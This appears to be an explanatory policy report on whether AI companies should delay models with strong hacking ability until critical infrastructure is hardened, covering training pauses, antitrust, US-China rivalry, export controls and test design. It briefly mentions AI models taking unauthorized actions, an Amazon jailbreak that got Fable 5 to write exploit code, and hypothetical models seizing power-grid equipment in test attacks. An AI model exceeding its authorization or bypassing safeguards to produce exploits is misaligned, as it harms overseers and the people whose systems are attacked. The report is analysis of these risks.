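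The training delay includes some hardening of Anthropic's own systems. The company said it had fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues, and it has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. These measures help preserve defenders' head start by making the models harder to steal, but they do not make outside systems, such as pump controllers, any harder to attack.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has come closer to giving hardening as a reason to wait. Axios reports that in July he said on a podcast that the industry might have to slow down to give "enough time for society to harden" against new capabilities. He didn't name any systems or any standard, and OpenAI's pauses in September depended on its own safeguards.

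Amodei (2026) would instead use the time mainly to study today's models and learn to align better ones, while the public debates how to use them. He wrote in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that the question about earlier proposals for a pause had always been what anyone would do with it.

### Do companies ever wait?

The delays of 2026 show that AI companies will sometimes hold a model back, which was reasonable to doubt after 2023. That year, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, asked every AI company to stop its largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no company paused.

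Recent examples suggest that companies will briefly delay work on new models while they keep selling existing ones. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) notes that the delay does not affect Anthropic's current models. When OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training in the summer, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) observed that neither company was stopping. Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. But a water utility that needs two years to replace its controllers would need about 17 six-week delays in a row.

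Rivals may also keep releasing models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November. The site is a weak source, but if its count is right, Google was releasing models while Anthropic waited, which is the outcome the waiting company in the table fears most.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he thinks competition can also push companies towards caution. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that after a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This could plausibly spread a practice that is easy to adopt. It is less likely to spread a long delay, because a rival could lose far more by delaying than by missing out on a few recruits.

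### Is withholding a kind of marketing?

Other critics think companies withhold models to make them look impressive. Mint reports that Amodei, who was OpenAI's research director during the GPT-2 delay, insisted then that the world needed time to prepare. By April 2026 his own company, Anthropic, had built and tested Mythos Preview, and it stood to gain if people thought the model extraordinary. The day before announcing it, Anthropic said its annualised revenue had reached $30 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. That figure is the company's own projection from recent sales, so it isn't the same measure as the revenue figures above.

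Investors do not seem to have minded the November delay, though the evidence is weak. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the company's shares were up 8%, but that was one day's rise in a price that was already swinging. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* says the company's value reached $2 trillion on 19 November, its first day of trading, and had since settled at around $1.3 trillion.

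The marketing theory does not explain OpenAI's delay well. Beaumont reports in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that the Wall Street Journal was the first to reveal the delay. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, then said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent, and OpenAI had to balance this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. A company seeking publicity would be unlikely to let a newspaper announce the delay and then admit that its model had fallen short.

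Mint concluded that the danger from Mythos Preview was credible, partly because Google had joined Glasswing despite competing with Anthropic. AISI's and Mozilla's own tests also supported that conclusion. Anthropic probably benefited from the attention, but that doesn't show the warning was false.

A related complaint is that safety rules would protect Anthropic from competition. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that only rich companies could afford the independent testing that Amodei wants the law to require. That is a good reason to examine his proposals carefully, but the flaws in Firefox are real regardless.

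### Who pays for a delay?

While a company holds a model back, users lose whatever it would have done for them. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later. If researchers need the next model to develop a treatment that will save 1,000 lives a week, delaying the model by six weeks would lead to 6,000 more deaths. If the treatment is already in a two-year clinical trial, it will probably arrive on the same day either way, and the delay would cause no additional deaths.

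Companies can avoid much of this cost by withholding only a model's hacking ability, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. A biologist using the model loses little from this restriction. Delaying training, however, postpones everything the model could do.

How much holding a model back hurts defenders outside the access programmes depends on which models attackers have. Before attackers could run GLM-5.3, a small software company without Mythos Preview lost some time it could have used to fix its code, but it did not fall behind attackers who relied on open models. Once attackers could run GLM-5.3, restrictions on similar models mostly limited the people who obeyed them.

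Delaying training can also hurt the defenders inside the programmes, who need each new model before attackers get one as good. Mathur reports Amodei's estimate that American models are generally 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is 12% to 23% of that lead. If Chinese developers kept working and no other company gave defenders an equally good model, the defenders' next head start would shrink by six weeks. Delaying the public release doesn't shorten the head start, as long as defenders get the finished model at once. Delaying the release is therefore usually better for hardening than delaying training.

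### Calls to slow down together

Because waiting alone is costly, companies and their employees have asked for a way to coordinate a delay. According to Axios, on 4 June Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a coordinated pause mechanism. By the end of July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition for the US government to support an international effort to slow AI development. Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording.

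The AI Daily Brief notes a common criticism that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself. The delays since then show that the criticism is partly true. But the signatories said competitive pressure kept any company from slowing down alone.

### Would an agreement to wait be legal?

In the United States, companies that agreed with each other to wait might be breaking competition law. Felstead, a legal researcher at the Center for Law & AI Risk, explains that Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms, but they condemn a few kinds without considering any justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, and a promise not to release a product looks very much like one.

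The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. In a scheme that Felstead takes from Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, a developer whose model fails a safety test stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal pact between the companies carries the most risk. Separate contracts with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, are easier to defend. The promises, notices and inspections that would let cautious companies trust one another would also help prove in court that they had made an agreement.

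Arguing that the pause was for safety might not help. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by claiming that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic about AI, because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people outside any deal. A company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation, triple damages and lawsuits from individual states.

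A joint hardening condition would probably be harder to defend than the testing scheme. It would hold back models that had passed every safety test, possibly for years, until other organisations had finished their repairs.

Competition law is less of an obstacle to other kinds of cooperation. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, suggests that companies could test each other's models, report accidents to one another and share computing power for safety work. He worries that the possibility of a lawsuit deters companies from doing so. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into new guidance on collaboration between competitors, which could clarify when a joint pause would get a full hearing in court.

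Congress could remove most of the problem by requiring developers to stop at a stated level of danger, because developers who stop to comply with a law are not conspiring with each other. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

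## How do governments and international rivalry bear on waiting?

Congress could order every American developer to wait, but the order would not bind developers in Beijing. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that President Trump has long argued that regulating AI would hold back American innovation and help China take the lead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls American AI companies' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

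Rivalry with China counts against waiting only if four things are true. China must be close to building an equally capable model, and its developers must be unwilling to hold that model back. A country must gain its advantage by releasing a model widely, not just by having it, and the time lost by waiting must matter.

### Does waiting help China?

China is close behind the United States in AI. In July, the leading open-weight models, all of them Chinese, were 4 to 7 months behind closed models at hacking. Bessent thinks Chinese companies are many years behind in making chips, which could widen the gap later. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

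It is less certain that Chinese developers won't wait. Z.ai at first held back the weights of GLM-5.3. They were public by 22 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), so the company waited ten weeks at most. That is short, but it may be longer than Anthropic's six-week delay of its next training run.

The argument is weakest in assuming that a country must release a model widely to benefit from it. A government can use a model, and its developer can keep improving it, while the public waits. For example, if an American company finishes a model in January and a Chinese company will finish an equal one in September, the United States can benefit from its model in the months between without releasing it widely.

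| What the American company delays by six months | Lead for US agencies and vetted defenders | Lead for ordinary customers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 months | 8 months |
| Public release | 8 months | 2 months |
| Training | 2 months | 2 months |

Delaying the public release might even slow the Chinese company down if it had hoped to train its own model on the American model's answers.

Wide release brings revenue and foreign customers who build their products on the model. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), openness has won Chinese companies trust and worldwide adoption but cost them revenue. An American company that withholds a good model could lose such customers to a Chinese rival, which would be a real but mainly commercial loss.

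How much the lost months matter depends on how fast AI improves. If AI systems soon do most AI research, a lead of a few months could grow into a very large gap in ability, and giving it up would be rash. But a developer can use an unreleased model for its own research, so this is a reason not to pause training or internal use, and it has little bearing on whether to delay public release.

The China argument is therefore strong against a training pause that only American companies observe. It is also strong against holding a model back for the years a water utility needs to secure its systems, since Chinese developers would probably publish an equally capable model long before then. It is weak against keeping one model's hacking ability from the public for a few months.

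### The country with more to lose

Rivalry can also be a reason to wait. When a hacking capability spreads, the country whose ministries and power grids are easiest to break into may lose the most, even if its own companies built the best model.

In December, US officials told the New York Times that China-linked hackers had most likely broken into government systems, including sensitive networks that the FBI and CIA use. Hindustan Times' *China-linked hackers likely breached US agencies like FBI and CIA, using AI* reports that the attackers used Artex, a tool that a Chinese engineer released in the summer to help defenders. Artex can attack many organisations in quick succession, typically by trying known, unpatched flaws. It is not yet clear how serious the breaches were. Trump responded that "we spy on China, they spy on us".

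This is better evidence for hardening than for delay. The attackers adapted an already available tool and tried known flaws, so withholding the next American model would not have stopped them.

Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, said that the United States "must get its own house in order", partly by hardening its networks, according to The National's *US cyber director who called Iran a ‘perpetual bad cyber actor’ departs* (2026). He lost his job in November after outages at banks, airlines, technology companies and federal agencies. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* attributes those outages to patches for flaws that AI had found. A government may therefore be blamed either for disruption from hurried repairs or for break-ins through flaws it left alone.

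China has vulnerable infrastructure too, and nobody has measured which country would lose more. Both governments have a selfish reason to slow the spread of hacking tools, so they could bargain over it without trusting each other much.

### Eighteen days of export controls

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could stop a release without passing a new law.

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order creating a system for the government to vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release. Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns* notes that developers could choose whether to take part. A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to a few Glasswing partners.

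At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to both models. The order covered people inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. American export rules can apply to them because giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the country counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

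The government cited national security. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details and that the company believed officials were worried about a jailbreak. The worry came from a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner and a major investor in Anthropic. The researchers had gotten Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

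IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* quotes a post by David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, giving the government's side. Sacks wrote that a "highly credible trusted partner" had found a way around the safeguards, and that Dario Amodei had refused when the administration asked him to fix the problem or remove the model.

Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking the model to read code and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, even the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

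The two accounts are compatible, since Anthropic may have refused to withdraw the model because it thought the finding was trivial. If Anthropic's tests are right, foreigners could have done everything in Amazon's demonstration without Fable 5. But Anthropic was evaluating a complaint about its own product, and one demonstration does not show everything a jailbreak could unlock.

On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export Mythos 5 or Fable 5. This ended what Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls an 18-day standoff. Fable 5 became available again the next day.

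By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming work more often. The company promised the government earlier access to powerful models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks and computing power for joint research. DW reports that Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them. The government imposed this safeguard condition after the release, and none of the published terms concerned the security of hospitals or waterworks.

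Officials could in principle use the same power to enforce a hardening condition, by refusing an export licence until named systems were secure, but it would be an awkward tool. Export controls restrict foreigners, so a company that could check nationality might keep selling the model to Americans, including criminals. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) already advises companies to consider such checks. The order worked because both models ran on computers Anthropic controlled, and no order could have recalled published weights. The order also left defenders who had been using Mythos 5 without it for at least two weeks.

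Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. It warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially stop all new releases if officials applied the same standard to every company. Its complaint about the process is fair regardless of who was right about the jailbreak, because a company can't fix a problem that officials won't describe.

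### Flaws that governments keep secret

Governments want their own systems hardened, but their intelligence agencies also break into other people's. An agency that knows of a zero-day in a popular phone can use it only until the maker fixes it, and the fix protects the agency's targets along with everyone else.

American intelligence, military and civilian agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to report a security flaw or keep it secret. They consider how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw and how useful it would be for spying. The rules the White House published in 2017 favour disclosure, but an agency may be unable to disclose a flaw if it bought the details under a secrecy agreement.

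EternalBlue, an exploit for Windows, shows the danger of keeping a software flaw secret. The National Security Agency reportedly used it for more than five years and told Microsoft about the flaw only when it feared the exploit had been stolen. A month after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw, a group called the Shadow Brokers published the exploit. The WannaCry attack then used it, disrupting about a third of England's NHS trusts.

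If AI makes rediscovery more common, agencies will lose their secret flaws sooner. If an agency expected to lose half of them within a year, far more than RAND's pre-AI figure implies, it would have more reason to report each flaw, because a rival may well know it too. It would also have more reason to resist a large hardening programme. An agency whose own models could quickly find replacements might not care much about either.

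Governments are now among the first users of new models, which makes this conflict more pressing. Anthropic has promised designated US agencies early access, and will take part in the clearinghouse for software flaws that the June executive order created. Agencies could use that access to repair American systems, or to collect flaws before the software's makers learn of them. Having the Treasury run the clearinghouse instead of an intelligence agency helps, but it offers little protection if intelligence agencies can read the reports before a patch is ready.

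Since 2021 China has required companies to report security flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning about them. Later that year an engineer at Alibaba's cloud division found a very serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging tool, and told its maintainers first. The ministry then suspended a partnership with the division for six months. If a Glasswing member privately reports a flaw to a Chinese equipment maker, the Chinese state may therefore know about it weeks before customers have a patch.

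### Allies and other countries

Allies had been gaining access before the June order, most recently when Glasswing expanded on 2 June. On 12 June the government barred all foreign nationals from the two newest models, with no public exception for allies. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but it lost access to the model along with everyone else. The controls were still in force on 22 June, when the Five Eyes agencies warned businesses that they had only months to prepare.

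The order did not cover the older Mythos Preview, so allied organisations that already had it could presumably continue their work. But they waited longer than American ones for its successor, Mythos 5. When the controls ended, Mythos 5 was limited to selected US organisations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*, and Anthropic was still discussing with the government when to give foreign partners access. American officials still have a say, because Anthropic reviews every applicant for its least restricted tier with them.

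The EU has little power over when American companies share their models, but it can require safer products. Its Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers that sell connected devices and software in Europe to fix flaws for a set support period, usually at least five years. Most of these duties begin in December 2027, but from September 2026 manufacturers must tell the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw. During debate on the bill, dozens of security experts warned that governments could misuse these reports for spying. Even so, the law would harden products regardless of which country's model finds the flaws.

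Indian businesses depend on AI models from both the United States and China. Anthropic has announced that Tata Consultancy Services will give Claude to 50,000 employees across 56 countries. Another order like June's could cut off their access to the newest models overnight. Other Indian companies build on open models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes how new Chinese export rules could make future releases of open models uncertain too.

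A downloaded model keeps working whatever either government decides, so companies in India have good reason to want open weights, even though the same weights help people attack Indian hospitals. American restrictions may push other countries towards the models that are hardest to control.

### What Trump has agreed to

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). "Super Intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary and has no legal force, and those measures would not make a company wait for anyone else's systems to be secure.

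Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He calls it "almost completely good", but accepts that it has some bad elements and needs watching.

His government has nevertheless started talks with China. On 20 September, Bessent proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York and left chip controls out of it (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Within a week, the two governments had announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical except that the American one says "Super Intelligence". The governments planned their next exchange for November.

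Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on serious harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. A quick call could stop a government from mistaking such an accident for an act of war, but it would not prevent the shutdown itself.

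Before the November meeting, Bessent said the two sides would discuss the channel and good practice in testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Trump and Xi Jinping met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions, but no written statement from the talks included this. The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would set "joint guardrails" on AI, but he did not explain what these would be or when they would apply. It is unclear whether officials held a separate exchange that month.

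Neither country has promised to delay a model. A limit on publishing the weights of models with strong hacking ability would be a sensible first safeguard, since both governments have complained about the misuse of such models.

American policy may also change after Democrats take control of Congress in January. Democratic Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Her party would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

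### Will China keep publishing strong models?

In a July speech at a conference in Shanghai, Xi Jinping called on countries to encourage open source and to keep AI secure and controllable. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argues that the Chinese government had not yet decided how to balance the two.

On 16 October two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export-control list, 23 of them related to AI. The draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for discovering vulnerabilities. It would also restrict exports of the weights of models that were trained on sensitive "important data" and either have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank in the world's top ten on measures such as performance (The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*,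 2026).

China's commerce ministry gives reasons for the proposed AI export controls much like those US officials might give. In *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times, a ministry spokesperson warns that malicious groups could use such technology to attack critical infrastructure and defence systems.

The draft has large exceptions. It does not cover technology that is already public, so it would not affect the copies of GLM-5.3 in circulation. Open-source exports could get automatic licences. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps, which makes sense for security because the company can filter their requests.

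Companies had to start registering exports at once, while the ministries took comments until 15 November. By 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, concludes that the government is making clear that it can shut off the supply, but is not doing so now.

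It is unclear how Chinese officials would treat a new open model that was very good at writing exploits. The automatic licences suggest they would let it out, but the ban on malicious-code technology suggests they would not. If they blocked such models, defenders elsewhere could get a longer head start without any American company delaying a release. Chinese agencies could still use the models at home.

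## What test would show that enough has been hardened?

If a government or company held a model back until important systems were secure, someone would have to decide when they were secure enough. That would require a measure of security, a passing score, a judge, and a date on which the wait would end whatever the score. None of the proposals for delay described earlier includes all four.

### Six possible measures

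The number of flaws fixed is the easiest thing to count, but it doesn't show how much work is left. Of the 41 real problems that Anthropic's scanner reported in curl, only five were vulnerabilities, all minor. Fixing all 41 would look like a big improvement but make curl hardly any safer. A careless developer could also score better than a careful one by having more flaws to fix.

The share of installed systems with the patch is more useful, but only if somebody knows how many systems there are. Suppose owners report that they have patched 9,500 of 10,000 pump controllers, or 95%. If they have forgotten another 2,000 unpatched controllers, the true share is 79%, and the forgotten ones are probably the least protected.

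The median time from disclosure to installation can also hide the worst cases. If 51 of 100 utilities install a patch within five days and the other 49 never do, the median is still five days at most. Measuring the time until 95% of machines have the patch would avoid this. But a software maker could still improve its score by announcing flaws later, because the measurement starts at disclosure.

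A fresh search with the withheld model comes closest to measuring what a release would give attackers. Outside teams run the model on the current version of a program and count the serious flaws it finds. A low count might only mean that they didn't search hard, so the judge has to estimate how many flaws they missed. A method ecologists use to count fish would help. Suppose one team finds 40 flaws and a second team, working separately, finds 50, including 20 of the first team's. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so its 50 are probably about half of all the flaws, which puts the total near 100. Together the teams have found 70, leaving about 30 undiscovered.

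This works only if the searches are independent, but two teams using the same model tend to find the same flaws. If 36 flaws were on both lists, the estimated total would be about 56, with only two left to find. That estimate might be right for attackers who use the same model but badly wrong for attackers who have the next model.

Authorised test attacks on copies of critical systems also reveal weak passwords and badly arranged networks, which a search of the code would miss. But a copy is usually tidier than the original because it leaves out forgotten equipment, such as a modem in a pumping station. Small tests also provide little evidence, since a network that falls to 10% of attacks would survive 20 independent attempts about 12% of the time. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of attacks succeed, testers would need about 300 failed attacks in a row.

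Recovery drills are misleading when each operator practises alone. If twenty water plants rely on one contractor who needs two days to restore each plant, every plant will pass its own drill, but if all twenty are attacked at once, the last one won't be running again for 40 days.

A sensible test would rely mainly on searches, attacks and drills, which outsiders can run themselves, because figures on fixes and patches usually come from the organisations being tested.

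### An illustrative condition

The numbers below are invented, to show what a complete condition might look like.

| Part | Illustration |
|---|---|
| What waits | Public access to the model's full hacking ability |
| Fresh search | Two outside teams each spend $20,000 of model time on each of 50 keystone programs, and find no new critical flaw in at least 45 |
| Installation | Owners have patched or disconnected 95% of the vulnerable firewalls and gateways that an outside scan found at the start |
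| Test attacks | The model takes control of equipment in no more than 9 of 300 attempts on copies of 30 water, power and hospital networks |
| Recovery | At least 24 of 30 operators, picked at random and given a day's notice, restore service within 72 hours in a drill |
| Judge | A public testing agency that the developer does not pay |
| End date | 180 days after the first defenders get the model, whatever the scores |

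The test allows up to six of the 30 operators to fail, so the slowest utility in the country could not delay every developer. Each round of searching would cost $2 million in model time, which a leading developer could easily afford.

On present evidence, the wait would probably last the full 180 days. Microsoft's figures suggest that network appliances can take more than a year to patch, so owners would have to disconnect many of them. By day 180, an open-weight model might be about as good at hacking as the withheld model, so a longer wait would do little more to hinder attackers.

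### How people could game or block it

A developer that wanted to release early could give the testers too little computing power or poor tools. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) observe in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that an AI system's abilities increasingly come from the software and computing power around the model. A company could therefore pass the test with a plain model and add better tools a month later. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating large developers instead of individual models. A judge with authority over the developer could order a new test after any large improvement, even if the company kept the same product name.

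Thezvi worries that any company could game the risk reports it writes. He says Anthropic has already written one framework to comply with California's law, in addition to its own scaling policy.

A rival could block the release too. Google and Microsoft both sell AI models and maintain software that would surely be among the 50 programs. Either could delay a competitor's release by putting off a few repairs. This would endanger their own customers, so they probably wouldn't leave serious flaws open for long, but outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a two-week delay was obstruction or careful testing.

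An operator could unplug its gateways on the day of the scan and reconnect them the next morning. A hospital that feared the release, or hoped for a larger subsidy, could fail on purpose by taking four days to restore its systems. The judge could replace it with a randomly chosen hospital, but could rarely prove that the failure was deliberate.

A government has its own reasons to interfere. An intelligence agency that relied on a secret flaw in one of the 50 programs would not want anyone to search that program thoroughly. A government that favoured the release could underfund the judge and let the deadline pass. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found this weakness in a proposed federal framework that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed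 its deadline, so the requirement's strength would depend on whether CAISI had enough staff to finish evaluations on time.

Officials could also be too strict with companies they disliked. Observer's *Why Clarity, Not Control, Will Define the Global Race to Govern A.I* (2026) describes the June order against Anthropic as an agency's judgement call rather than the application of a written law. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said the episode convinced him that Washington needed a permanent body, and he proposed one modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded group that polices Wall Street under government supervision. Such a body would know the technology well, but its funding would come from companies that wanted its approval to release models.

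### Is a test that nobody can pass a ban?

New code will keep introducing flaws and stronger models will keep finding them, so an opponent could fairly argue that the world will never pass a strict test, and that requiring one before deployment amounts to a permanent ban.

A fixed maximum delay addresses this objection. In the illustration, a company would wait at most 180 days. But a deadline also gives everyone less reason to work on hardening, because operators know the delay will end even if they do nothing, and the company only has to wait.

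The rule could keep some of the pressure by taking 30 days off the wait for each of the four thresholds met. A company that met all four would wait 60 days. If a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 10%, as in the earlier example, each 30 days would be worth roughly $550 million to the company, so it might gain by paying for gateways and spare pumps that the utilities couldn't afford.

The end date should apply only to hardening. If a model takes over power grids in half of the test attacks and its filters don't work, releasing it on day 181 would be reckless. Leaving a safeguard condition without an end date is fairer than doing the same for hardening, because the company can meet the safeguard condition through its own work.

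### What existing rules test instead

None of the main company frameworks or laws makes a release wait for outside systems to be secure.

| Rule | What it tests or requires |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Whether the company's own protections are strong enough for what its models can do |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability, and whether OpenAI's safeguards are good enough for that level |
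| EU AI Act | Whether developers of the most capable models have assessed and reduced large-scale risks, and protected the models from theft |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Whether large developers disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents |

OpenAI's April 2025 framework refers to the world's defences. A model can reach its highest level of cyber risk by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. If those systems became harder to break into, fewer models would reach that level. But a model that does reach it triggers stronger safeguards at OpenAI, rather than repairs to vulnerable systems elsewhere, such as a waterworks.

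The EU AI Act classes AI systems that serve as safety components in water or electricity supply as high-risk and requires them to meet standards for accuracy and security. This rule falls short of a hardening condition because it covers only the AI inside a utility, not whether the utility could withstand an attack by somebody else's AI. Observer reports that the EU has postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027.

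The state laws are milder. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, describes all three as transparency legislation. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international rules up to June 2026, finds that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by ARI, an American group that campaigns for AI regulation, argues that no law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. This is a fair criticism of the state laws, which mostly require a company to publish a safety plan without setting a standard for it, but it is too sweeping if it includes the EU, which can order a developer to withdraw a dangerous model.

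### Power to block a release

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) details how the regulator that Amodei wants might work. The rules would cover developers that train models using more than 10^25 calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Independent evaluators would assess four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse.

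In one version, the agency could act only on specific violations, such as a missing required report, an unqualified evaluator, too little time or access for the evaluator, or an evaluation that found a significant risk of catastrophe even with the safeguards working. The agency could then seek fines, a ban on further releases or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. It might have to persuade a court first, to prevent abuse.

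An evaluator could count hardening in a company's favour, because the same model is less likely to cause a catastrophe if equipment such as pumps is not connected to the internet. But Anthropic's framework has no instruction to check for this. It covers hardened infrastructure separately, as a joint project for governments and industry, and warns that the work takes years. Anthropic proposed both a power to block releases and a programme of hardening, but did not make either depend on the other.

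### Power to pause training

Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that on 30 November Amodei went further and proposed that regulators be able to stop a company from training a dangerous model or using it internally, as well as from releasing it. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve its successor, to give people time to study the stronger model. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait itself.

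According to Johnson, Amodei suggested two ways to slow the whole industry. A law could limit the computing power that companies use for research, or it could block training and deployment until safeguards caught up. He prefers the second because it rewards companies for building safer technology. A federal centre could decide when a pause was warranted.

OpenAI responded within hours. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a series of capability levels, with a company having to prove that it could handle the risks of each level before moving up to it. OpenAI would measure ability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text. This measure is doubtful because, as OpenAI's chief scientist conceded, laboratories calculate it differently, which makes their scores hard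 to compare. The proposal also does not specify who would judge whether a company was ready to move up.

Critics quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* think Amodei's plan is too weak. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI says nothing in the plan would stop AI progress from speeding up dramatically. In September, Amodei argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Gaining one year would take about four 90-day waits, which gives Yoon's criticism some support.

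Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object that nobody knows how to test reliably for a model's future dangers, so companies might carry on as before with official approval. This is a serious problem for any safeguard condition, but a smaller one for a hardening condition, because an inspector can at least check for known routes of attack.

Others doubt Anthropic's sincerity. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI points out that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted would have limited the government's power to block models, except where catastrophe was imminent. UA.News reports that one of the lobbyists later promised to revise the draft. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that outsiders can't verify even Anthropic's own training delay, because the company set the original date and will decide when the work is good enough. An outside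 judge would fix that, which is an argument for the law Amodei says he wants.

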